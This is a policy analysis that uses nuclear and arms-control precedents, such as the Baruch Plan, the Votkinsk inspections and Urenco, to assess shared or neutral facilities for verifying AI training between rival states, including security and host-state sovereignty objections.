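|---|---|---|
| **Between rivals** | | |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (refused) | A UN authority | Everything, as owner |
| Missile factories under the INF Treaty, 1988–2001 | The host country | Large cargo leaving the gate |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 (never applied) | The host country | A few yes-or-no facts about sealed containers |
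| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 (never opened) | Both countries | Data on missile launches |
| Huawei center in Britain, from 2010 | Huawei, under British oversight | Source code and equipment |
| **Among allies or partners** | | |
| Intelsat, from 1964 | An American company at first | Technical data, open to all members |
| Urenco, from 1971 | Three governments, by consensus | Almost nothing inside the centrifuges |
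| Eurodif, from 1973 | France | No enrichment technology |
| Angarsk center, from 2007 | Russia | No enrichment technology |
| IAEA fuel bank, approved in 2010 | Kazakhstan as host, the IAEA as owner of the fuel | The stored fuel |

### The plan that Moscow refused

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed putting the dangerous parts of the atomic industry under international control. The idea came from five consultants to the State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They started by studying inspection and unanimously concluded that it could not work on its own.

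They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors if a national government ran it. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, including where scientists worked. Few good engineers would want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people trying to deceive them, because they could not find a factory whose principle of operation they had never heard of.

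The consultants therefore wanted a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. States could operate safer reactors under license. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would be illegal, so inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's motives. MAGIC's ban on advanced training outside a single consortium follows the same logic.

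The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in, and the consultants expected any UN guard to be little more than a token. They relied instead on spreading the plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs. A single neutral AI site would not have this balance, because whoever seized it would take everyone's chips.

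President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, and Baruch changed it before presenting it. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, recounts that mining executives objected to international ownership, and that Baruch's team replaced it with a vaguer "dominion" over raw materials. Baruch also insisted that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let an outside body interfere in a state's internal affairs.

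Moscow accepted inspection in principle. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces cables from Stalin's files, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. They would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN's atomic commission endorsed Baruch's proposals at the end of that year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto blocked them. The US Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. Diplomats kept talking until November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

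The plan's terms favored the United States, which could have gone on making bombs during the early stages. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. China could make a similar complaint about an agreement that froze an American lead in chips. But better terms might not have helped, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether international ownership can work, and better evidence that a country close to catching up has little reason to stop.

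The plan also depended on a technical forecast that proved wrong. The consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it useless for bombs but still usable in reactors, and they relied on this to decide which activities nations could safely keep. Wu found that 25 years later, nobody had demonstrated the idea. Prospectors had also found uranium where the experts of 1946 did not expect it.

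### Thirty inspectors at a missile factory

The best precedent for inspection between rivals is the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years. They watched every truck that left to make sure none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules company plant in Utah.

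The host kept control of its factory, and the inspectors stayed outside the production halls. Checking missiles at the gate was difficult because Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the SS-20. The Americans installed a large X-ray machine that imaged only part of each missile through its canister, which was enough to tell the two types apart without exposing the whole design.

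In March 1990, during a dispute over how the Americans were using the scanner, the Soviets sent three missiles out of the gate without letting the Americans scan them. The two governments settled the dispute and the inspections went on. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections continued after the Soviet Union collapsed later that year and ended in 2001, as specified in the treaty.

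Thirty people could monitor the Votkinsk factory, while the consultants of 1946 wanted 300 for an enrichment plant, because the Votkinsk inspectors had the much easier task of checking whether a very large object was leaving. Counting the chips at a data center is a similar task, but finding out what the chips are computing is closer to the job that the consultants thought hopeless.

The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile. American intelligence officials dated the missile's development to the mid-2000s, after the resident inspectors had left. The inspectors probably would have missed it anyway, since they were watching one factory and the missile came from elsewhere. Inspectors at a well-guarded AI site would likewise miss computing done elsewhere.

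### Checks and centers that never opened

The Trilateral Initiative came closer to doing what a neutral verification facility would have to do. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons, without revealing the shape or exact composition of the parts inside. Detectors would measure the radiation, and a computer behind an "information barrier" would compare the readings with agreed thresholds. Inspectors would see only a green or red light for each question, such as whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded a set amount.

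Engineers built prototypes and showed them to both governments. The host had to be sure that the equipment leaked nothing, and the inspectors had to be sure that the green light was genuine, so each wanted to examine the device last. Harack and colleagues hope to solve the same problem for AI monitoring equipment by having both sides examine it together. Negotiators also drafted a model agreement, but neither government ever put its plutonium under the system. The work shows that rivals can design a check with a yes-or-no answer. It does not show whether they would trust one in use, and the measurement was far simpler than testing an AI model.

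In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum to create a jointly run Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Five years earlier, Russian radar operators had briefly mistaken a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. American and Russian officers would have worked together at the center around the clock, sharing warnings of missile launches. The center never opened. Officials could not agree on who would pay taxes on the American equipment and who would be liable for accidents, and as relations cooled, neither president pushed hard enough to settle these disputes.

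A temporary version of the center had already worked. Over the New Year of 2000, Russian officers joined Americans at an air force base in Colorado in case the Y2K bug produced false missile warnings. Moscow had suspended cooperation in spring 1999 because of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but resumed it in time. The temporary center had a fixed date and addressed a danger that both sides feared equally, whereas the permanent one had no deadline and could be postponed. Disputes over tax and liability clauses are probably as much a concern for a shared AI site as espionage.

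### Examining a rival's software

Britain's arrangement with the Chinese company Huawei is the only one of these cases that dealt mainly with software. In 2010, Huawei opened a center near Oxford where engineers examined the equipment it sold to British telephone networks. Huawei owned the building and paid the staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014, a board led by a senior British intelligence official oversaw their work. Huawei protected its source code, the main secret, by keeping the examination on its own premises.

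The engineers found many flaws. In 2018 the board reported that it could offer "only limited assurance" that Britain had the risks under control, partly because the engineers could not confirm that the source code they had read produced the software running in the networks. A year later, British officials said they thought poor engineering, not the Chinese government, had caused the defects. This was only partly reassuring, because an attacker could exploit an accidental flaw just as well as a deliberate one.

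In 2020 Britain banned purchases of new Huawei equipment for its 5G networks and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions that would have forced Huawei to switch to chips British officials did not think they could vet. Britain knew Huawei's products in detail after ten years of examining them, but that was not enough to sustain the arrangement once the supply chain changed. AI developers replace their software and chips more often than telephone companies do, so an examiner would have even less time to catch up.

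### Urenco and the theft of its designs

Allies have gone much further than rivals in sharing sensitive plants. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1971 to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can make either reactor fuel or material for bombs. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, put its share of the world market at nearly 30 percent. A committee of the three governments oversees the company and decides by consensus, so any of them can block a new plant abroad or a sale of shares.

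Those controls did not protect the designs at first. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs for Pakistan, and the technology later reached Libya and Iran. Iraqi agents also stole some designs. These thefts occurred in a project shared by three friendly democracies, with no inspectors from a rival state on site.

The governments responded by sharing less. Since at least the mid-1990s they have used a common system for protecting data, backed by their police and counterintelligence services. A separate company now holds the designs, and in principle the enrichment plants' operators run the centrifuges without access to the technology inside. Hibbs and Rengifo point out that some people still need certain design details, such as nuclear regulators judging whether a plant is safe and the workers who assemble the centrifuges.

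The black-box approach works well for centrifuges because operators can run them without knowing how they are made. The nearest equivalent in AI is to let members send requests to a model without giving them its weights. This separation would be harder to keep during training, when engineers regularly need to look inside the model to diagnose problems.

Even allies attach conditions to sharing enrichment secrets. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), which covers later plants in the United States, requires people who handle classified information to have clearance from their own government and approval from the agency representing one of the two sides. Documents must travel by diplomatic bag, approved encryption or another agreed secure method. If one side loses a secret, it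 must tell the other without delay. Each government therefore relies on the others' background checks, which Washington and Beijing would not do.

Urenco's members also struggled to pool their technology. An IAEA expert group reported in 2005 that the founders had planned to develop a single centrifuge, but each had already spent heavily on its own design and would not abandon it, so in 1974 they agreed to continue separately. The partners at first owned new plants in equal thirds, but the national share rose to two-thirds and then to 90 percent before the company brought everything back together. Members of a common AI project would arrive with competing models and might go through the same cycle.

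### Iran's money in a French plant

Eurodif was a simpler arrangement than Urenco. Five countries shared the cost and output of one enrichment plant in France, and only France had the technology. This protected the technology better than Urenco did, but it left the other partners dependent on French decisions.

Iran joined Eurodif under the Shah. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, Iran lent $1 billion in 1974 for the right to buy 10 percent of the enriched uranium, and paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. After the 1979 revolution, the new government canceled the deal and demanded its money back. The resulting lawsuit lasted until 1991, when Iran received $1.6 billion. American prices had more than doubled since the loan, so the refund was worth less than the original sum. By then Iran wanted the fuel again, but France replied that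 the contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

Iran remained a part-owner of Eurodif. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007), Iran's atomic agency held 40 percent of a company that owned 25 percent of Eurodif, an indirect stake of 10 percent. The stake gave Iran no technology and no right to uranium, and France was withholding the dividend because of UN sanctions.

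Both governments could defend what they did, since Iran had canceled first and France had good reason not to supply a country under suspicion. But Iran concluded that foreign suppliers were unreliable and used the episode to argue for enriching uranium at home. The lesson for a state considering a shared AI site is that owning shares or chips does little good if another government controls access to the site.

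Italy took 23 percent of Eurodif's output, then built fewer reactors than planned and had to pay for fuel it could not use. The IAEA's experts concluded that a multinational plant, like a national one, needs a solid economic justification.

### Later attempts to guarantee supply

Governments studied shared nuclear plants repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s. The IAEA's experts list several large efforts, including a study of regional fuel centers and a group on storing plutonium under international control. Most found the idea technically feasible and economically attractive, but none led to a facility, mainly because countries couldn't agree on what a state had to promise to take part.

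Russia and Kazakhstan founded an international enrichment center at Angarsk, Siberia, in 2007. Armenia and Ukraine joined later, each with a 10 percent share. As at Eurodif, the partners had a claim on the fuel but no access to the technology. Ukraine was a part-owner when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but its small share gave it no power over Russia.

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan gives the host less power, because the agency owns the uranium and decides who may buy it. The bank is a last resort for countries whose normal supply has failed for political reasons. Donors gave $150 million, a third of it from an American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in 2015, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019.

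The facility was a simple warehouse for metal cylinders, and no major power was trying to stop it, but filling it still took almost nine years. The agency had to negotiate the host agreement, safety standards for the site and transit through neighboring countries. A neutral AI facility would be far more complicated and would hold things its members urgently wanted to steal. States could probably move faster if they were frightened enough, but Harack and colleagues' advice to start construction early looks sensible.

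### Intelsat's success without the Soviet Union

Intelsat, the satellite organization that inspired the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, shows that a leading country may share control by choice. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built a global system alone but wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. The 1964 interim agreement gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes. Important decisions also required the support of members holding another 12.5 percent of the votes, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans.

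COMSAT, a private company that the American government had set up for the purpose, managed the Intelsat system. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent. Members had free access to the inventions and technical data, so Intelsat had few secrets from them. Armed forces used separate systems.

American dominance of Intelsat lasted less than a decade. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Competition from other satellites and undersea cables then wore away Intelsat's near-monopoly, and the members privatized it in 2001.

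Intelsat's record is good for a commercial partnership, but the Soviet Union never joined and set up a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. This did little harm because a second satellite network did not threaten anyone, whereas a second project training frontier AI would be what the members of the first one feared. Intelsat also did not have to verify anything about Soviet satellites, so it offers no help with verification.

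### Patterns across 33 treaties

Individual cases can mislead because writers tend to choose the ones that suit them. In June 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published an analysis by Andersson Sundén and colleagues of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties used their own inspectors 95 percent of the time and an international institution 4.9 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used an international institution 47.4 percent of the time.

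The analysis recommends a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, because hundreds of states can't easily coordinate inspections of one another and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. But for an agreement between the United States and China alone, the record of bilateral agreements favors having the two countries inspect each other, as the Americans and Soviets did at Votkinsk and in Utah, over using a neutral staff.

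All ten clauses protecting spy satellites and similar national means of observation were in two-party treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which borrows a clause protecting such observation for a coalition that many states could join, would therefore be new. Institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud use, with visits to investigate anything unusual.

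They also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. States have tended not to demand a special inspection when the suspect had a powerful ally. With an automatic trigger, no state would have to make an accusation, but the trigger would conflict with the veto that the draft agreement gives the United States and China over inspections on their own soil.

These figures describe how governments designed their treaties, and a popular design may not be an effective one. The 33 treaties also include only those that governments managed to conclude, so they leave out failures, such as the Baruch Plan, that might be the most informative cases for AI.

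### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference is that anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and even a trillion weights fit on a pocket-sized drive. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but guards at a training site would have to search everyone and control every cable. A theft would also do damage much sooner. Pakistan needed years to turn stolen drawings into working centrifuges, whereas a thief could run a stolen model as soon as enough chips were available. A missile destroyed under a treaty is gone, but nobody can prove that they have deleted the last copy of a model.

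Chips are closer to uranium, since both are physical and hard to do without. But uranium had few uses outside the atomic industry, so the Authority could have treated any unlicensed mine as a warning, whereas companies everywhere use AI chips for lawful work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make the same point by comparison with chemical weapons, noting that an inspector can test for the nerve agent sarin, but that the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Someone inspecting a cluster has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is more often a matter of opinion than of measurement.

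Frontier training is also central to AI developers' business. Hercules made missiles for a government that had agreed to the inspections, and it had no customers to lose by admitting Soviet inspectors. The mining companies that lobbied Baruch had only a modest business to protect, and they still got the plan changed. AI developers would have far more at stake, and they employ many of the people a government would need to write the rules.

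Those same people would be expensive to hire as inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even so, thirty resident inspectors at $1 million each would cost only $30 million a year, or 1 percent of the price of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. Governments could afford that if they were willing to exceed international agencies' pay scales. Recruiting people with no ties to the companies under inspection might be harder.

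Nuclear inspectors can also visit infrequently. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly one at each facility every five months, and relies on cameras and seals between visits. A developer could finish a 90-day training run in that time. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools separately, because critics often reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI" as a whole. Krawec rates a public database of news, research and shipping records as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. A compulsory list of the hardware in each data center gets a low feasibility rating because no international body has the authority to demand it, a political problem that better technology would not solve.

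Finally, the rules for AI facilities would go out of date much faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI capabilities advance in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Better training methods would also keep weakening any limit on computing operations, and governments could not renegotiate a treaty often enough to keep up. They would have to let a technical body change the limits. The consultants of 1946 wanted the Atomic Development Authority to have a similar power to redraw the line between safe and dangerous work. Such a body would give foreign officials a continuing say over a country's most valuable industry, which is much of what Gromyko objected to.

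## The security objection: secrets inside a shared building

Urenco lost its centrifuge designs to theft even though no rival state had anyone on the premises. A security official in Washington or Beijing would ask why secrets would be safer in a building full of a rival's engineers and equipment. A government can expel the inspectors after a theft, but it can't get the secret back, and it may not learn of the theft for years.

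The official would worry about a model's weights, which a thief could use at once, and about training methods, which would help a rival build its own models. Customers' data and military uses would also be at risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes frontier training sites as an unprecedented concentration of value and predicts that hostile states and insiders will target them. At a shared site, one successful operation could expose two countries' secrets.

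The Verifier has to protect its tests for dangerous abilities, and its questions might also reveal what its spies know. Harack and colleagues give the example of comparing a country's declared power grid with the Verifier's own estimate, which could show the Prover how much the Verifier knows.

The four arrangements expose different secrets to different people:

| Arrangement | Secrets within reach | Who might reach them |
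|---|---|---|
| Inspected national data center | Site layout, chip numbers and security routines | Foreign inspectors and the makers of their equipment |
| Neutral verification facility | Sampled weights, data and code; the Verifier's tests | The other side's engineers and the host state |
| Shared site, separate national runs | Everything used in training, plus customers' requests if the model runs there | The other tenant, maintenance staff and the host state |
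| Shared site, one common project | Everything the project knows | Members' staff, and any government that recruits one of them |

Each record sent to a neutral verification facility includes a complete set of weights, so sampling protects them less than it seems to. In the 90-day run described earlier, 60 sampled records would cover only 0.06 percent of the training, but a single record from the last week would give a thief an almost finished model. The facility therefore has to guard weights as carefully as the training site does.

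### How secrets could get out

A rival can bribe or threaten staff, and even an honest engineer remembers what he saw. Data can also leave over an approved or hidden network connection. Computers also leak information through radio waves, sound and small changes in power use, all of which depend on what they are doing. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes how the researcher Wim van Eck reconstructed the picture on a computer screen from its stray radio waves in 1985.

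Someone could also tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* urges the US government to discourage the use of Chinese components in AI data centers because of the risk of theft and sabotage. A building shared with China would, by agreement, contain some Chinese equipment.

Verification itself creates new routes for secrets to get out, because evidence of compliance has to leave the site fairly continuously. Harack and colleagues note that very frequent power readings can carry data out, although averages over longer periods don't pose the same danger.

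Limiting how fast data can leak protects large secrets much better than small ones. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take about 100 years to leak, while a page of notes on how to train it would take about five seconds. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes training methods as far harder to contain than weights because the knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

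### The highest security level

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, defines five levels of protection for weights. It covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A site at the highest level, SL5, could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data center was thought able to withstand a serious attack by a competent state, and that reaching that point would take years of intense work.

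The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, is drafting detailed requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. That budget is about a third of the price of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster.

The draft would keep weights in an isolated part of a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from copying the weights through the cables even if other defenses failed. The rooms would have radio shielding, double-door entrances and no wireless devices. Two people with the highest clearance would always have to be present, and everyone else would need an escort.

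The group wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Its draft leaves open whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help. It also reports gaps in current chips. The memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and the makers' security promises exclude physical attacks. That exclusion matters more at a shared site, where a rival's staff would work near the machines.

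*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments can provide some of what SL5 requires, including counterintelligence support against foreign infiltration. At a shared site, two counterintelligence services would have to protect the same building while each suspected the other.

A data center that only runs finished models is easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could reach SL5 for such a site today with proven technology, including devices that let data flow in only one direction. The site would have few connections, fixed software and very limited physical access. RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step.

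A neutral verification facility could operate under those restrictions more easily than a training site, where engineers keep changing the code. But it would have to rerun parts of training as well as run finished models. It would also have to protect two rivals from each other, which is harder than protecting one owner from outsiders.

### Defenses for a building with two owners

One way to adapt SL5 is to give each country a separate hall. Each would vet its own staff, choose its own chips and guard its own inner door, while both sides guarded the outer walls. Foreign inspectors would enter the halls only under escort. They would still have to see enough to rule out hidden equipment, which might expose a few secrets. Cankaya suggests that the Prover could insist on inspection teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

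An air gap would block remote attacks. Couriers could bring encrypted files and deliver the decryption keys separately. But Harack and colleagues warn that stopping every leak through radio signals, sound or people is much harder than unplugging the cables. Governments also need to know that the monitoring equipment inside still works, which requires sending some information out. One low-tech suggestion is to signal results with flags that both sides can see from far outside the building.

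The defenses in MIRI's study of shielding are much cheaper because the study accepts that a few thousand bits per second might escape. They combine metal enclosures, filters on power cables, radio jammers, sensors and surprise inspections. MIRI estimates that the parts for a group of eight racks, which itself costs $32 million, would cost $35,000 to $150,000, assuming mass production. At that rate, the parts for 100,000 chips in racks of 72 would cost about $6 million to $26 million. Guards and inspections would add to this, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

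The estimate comes from three weeks of desk research, and MIRI expects that states would want to build and attack a prototype before relying on the design. The design is also mainly meant to stop a Prover from secretly using its own chips. Occasional checks may be enough to deter that, but they are less useful against theft, because finding a hidden transmitter a week after it has sent out a training method doesn't get the method back.

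Mutual code review is useful for the software that checks compliance, which both sides can read before it runs. Harack and colleagues would also publish parts of this software and pay outsiders to find flaws. Neither side could safely let the other review its training code, because reading it would reveal the training methods. Review can also miss attacks that leak data by combining approved operations that are harmless individually. Thiergart and colleagues report that current systems lack a way to prevent such attacks.

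Limiting each verdict to one bit greatly reduces what the Verifier learns, but many verdicts together can still reveal a lot. The answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among about a million, so a Verifier could use a series of compliance questions to work out something else, such as the design of a model. The Prover can cap the number of questions and review them in advance, but it can't read the Verifier's secret tests. Harack and colleagues suggest that the Prover could run its own checks on the hidden material, and perhaps call in a human assessor if those were inconclusive.

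Assessors would be most useful for documents short enough for a person to read and understand, such as a plan for using a model. Harack and colleagues suggest making the later restrictions on assessors' work more bearable by showing them the most sensitive material early in their term, so that they can do less sensitive work while the restrictions last. A ban on working for governments or AI companies might suit a neutral assessor, but it can't apply to a rival's own inspectors, who already work for a government.

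Machines can at least be wiped, and Amodo has tested ways to prove that they have been. In one test described by samdorey, a small computer wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory, along with an attached disk. A larger system has to wipe all its devices at once, or data could survive by moving from one to another. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches, and it expects up to a gigabyte in a large system might remain unwiped. A gigabyte is too small to hold a frontier model's weights, but it can hold the text of more than a thousand books.

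For rare and very sensitive checks, the two sides could destroy the machines instead. Replacing the 180 chips needed for the monthly check described earlier would cost about $5.4 million at $30,000 per chip.

The published work therefore covers only parts of the problem: wiping on individual machines, shielding designs that exist only on paper, and a secure design for finished models. Harack and colleagues know of no public solution to some of the security problems, and say that letting two rivals verify the building makes these problems harder. They don't consider the problems impossible to solve, and they regard developing such a facility, or discovering that it can't work, as a major crux for AI verification.

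### Military computing

Armed forces would have more to hide than companies, including where their chips are. A rival that saw the requests a military sent to a model might learn about its plans. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and only to a limited extent after five years of serious effort.

The simplest solution is to leave military computing out of shared sites. Harack and colleagues also advise states to build AI data centers away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections expose less. But a military exemption could undermine the agreement. If a country with 2 million chips exempted 5 percent of them, inspectors would be unable to see 100,000 chips, enough for the frontier run assumed earlier.

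Sealed data centers in shipping containers, the highly speculative idea introduced earlier, would let armed forces hide their chips while still reporting on them. Shipping containers are common and need no unusual infrastructure that might reveal their position. A rival could still use sensor readings to help locate a container, because the readings might record when an outside event reached it. To reduce this risk, Harack and colleagues suggest shielding, less precise sensors, and analyzing the readings only with code that the owner has inspected.

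They also doubt that armed forces would agree to detailed records of everything their chips do, although summary figures might still reassure a rival. The larger weakness is that nobody from the other side can guard a container whose location is secret. The Verifier would have to rely on seals, sensors and hardware keys, and shared sites are supposed to reduce that reliance. Containers might work for a small military reserve, but they are a poor basis for exempting enough chips to train a frontier model.

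### If rivals already steal the secrets

Supporters of shared sites can reply that rivals already steal secrets, so a well-guarded shared site might expose little more. Harack and colleagues agree in the extreme case where spies have already learned everything a check might reveal, because the Prover then loses nothing by allowing the check. They also think the intense scrutiny of a jointly verified site might make it more secure. Today's civilian data centers probably can't stop a determined state, so keeping a model at home is not a safe alternative.

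But Harack and colleagues also think espionage is unlikely to give a state reliable, continuing access to everything its rival computes. If it did, states would have much less need for inspectors. A spy might steal one finished model without being able to follow the training of the next, while staff at a shared site would be close to every run. The reply is therefore stronger for weights that a rival could already steal than for new training methods or military work.

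The security objection also depends on timing. If developers reach SL5 in their own facilities by 2029, a shared site would have to meet the same standard with a rival in the building. Otherwise, joining it would make them less secure. A government that expects its own defenses to improve has a reason to delay joining.

The most direct evidence would be counterintelligence assessments of what rivals have already stolen from each country. The reply would be persuasive if these showed that a rival regularly obtained recent weights and training methods, but the official's objection would stand if they showed only old or partial thefts. Governments rarely publish such assessments and would be especially reluctant to show them to the rival concerned.

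A public experiment could provide some evidence. Skilled attackers could try to steal a dummy model and a dummy training method from a developer's ordinary data center, then from a prototype shared site where some of them worked as inspectors. The reply would gain support if they stole no more from the shared site, and would fail if working inside made theft much easier. Even a good result would leave doubt about an attack by a state with 1,000 experts and years to prepare. Lucid's planned tests don't address this question, because its attackers will try to deceive the monitoring equipment rather than use it to steal from the data center's owner.

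## The sovereignty objection: host states, seizure and exit

Members of a shared site could lose the facility even if it never leaked a secret, because the host country's courts, police or army could seize it. A government that considers frontier AI vital to its survival would be reluctant to put most of its chips there, even if it trusted the current host government, because a later one might be less friendly.

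A state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that several states can therefore claim authority over one data center. If an American cloud company ran a shared site in Switzerland with help from a Chinese contractor, a Swiss judge could order a search of the building, the US government could demand data from the cloud company, and the Chinese government could demand data from the contractor. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to meet such demands wherever the data are.

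Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 18 percent of 775 data center projects outside the United States, but 48 percent by value. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of the projects and 5 percent by value. These figures are rough, because the data stop in 2024, probably undercount Chinese companies and include many projects with no known operator. Still, hiring a commercial operator for a shared site could easily give one rival an extra legal claim to it. A joint institution would be safer, although home governments could still pressure its staff.

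A legal claim gives a government control only if that government can enforce it. The host state has the advantage because its police can reach the site.

### Embassies and data embassies

A treaty could exempt the site from much of the host's law, as treaties do for embassies. An embassy remains part of the host's territory, but the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 bars the host's officials from entering without permission and protects the premises from search and requisition. The host must also protect the building, even if the two countries go to war. International organizations usually get similar immunities through agreements with their hosts, and the institution running a shared site could ask for the same.

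Some governments have extended the idea to computers. A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, where a state keeps its data abroad under this kind of immunity. Estonia set up the first one, in Luxembourg, under an agreement signed in 2017. The site holds copies of essential records, such as the land register, so that the Estonian state could keep working if an invasion or cyberattack disabled its computers at home. The two countries wrote a separate agreement because the Vienna Convention was meant for diplomatic missions. A training site would need its own agreement for the same reason. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign states keep data there under their own laws.

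The Estonian case shows that lawyers can write such an agreement. It provides little evidence about whether a host would honor one under pressure, since Estonia and Luxembourg are allies and Luxembourg would gain almost nothing by seizing backup records.

Embassies have suffered more serious violations. In November 1979, Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages, and Iran's new leaders backed the students. That December, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to free the hostages. It ruled against Iran again in May 1980, but Iran held 52 of them until January 1981. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former Ecuadorian vice president. Mexico broke off diplomatic relations, but Ecuador kept him in custody.

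Harack and colleagues also use the embassy comparison. The owners of a site could guard it themselves, as states guard their embassies, but the host could always take it by force, and the parties have to plan for that. The host could also interfere without breaking in, by refusing visas to engineers, holding up spare parts at customs or cutting the power.

Raids on embassies are rare partly because nearly every state has embassies abroad that others could raid in return. A neutral country hosting an AI site would probably have nothing comparable at risk. The threat of sanctions and damage to its reputation might deter it from seizing the site in normal times, but less so in a crisis.

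### Who would end up with the chips

Suppose states A and B each own one unit of compute. Each places 0.6 in a shared site and keeps 0.4 at home, so the site holds 1.2. What each side could use after a breakdown depends on who controls the building:

| What happens | State A | State B | Neutral host |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement holds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A hosts the site and seizes it | 1.6 | 0.4 | None involved |
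| A neutral host seizes the site | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Someone disables everything in the site | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If state A hosts the site and seizes it, A has four times as much compute as state B. If both states had kept their chips at home under inspection, A could have expelled the inspectors but would have had only as much compute as B. A shared site on a member's territory can therefore make breakout more tempting.

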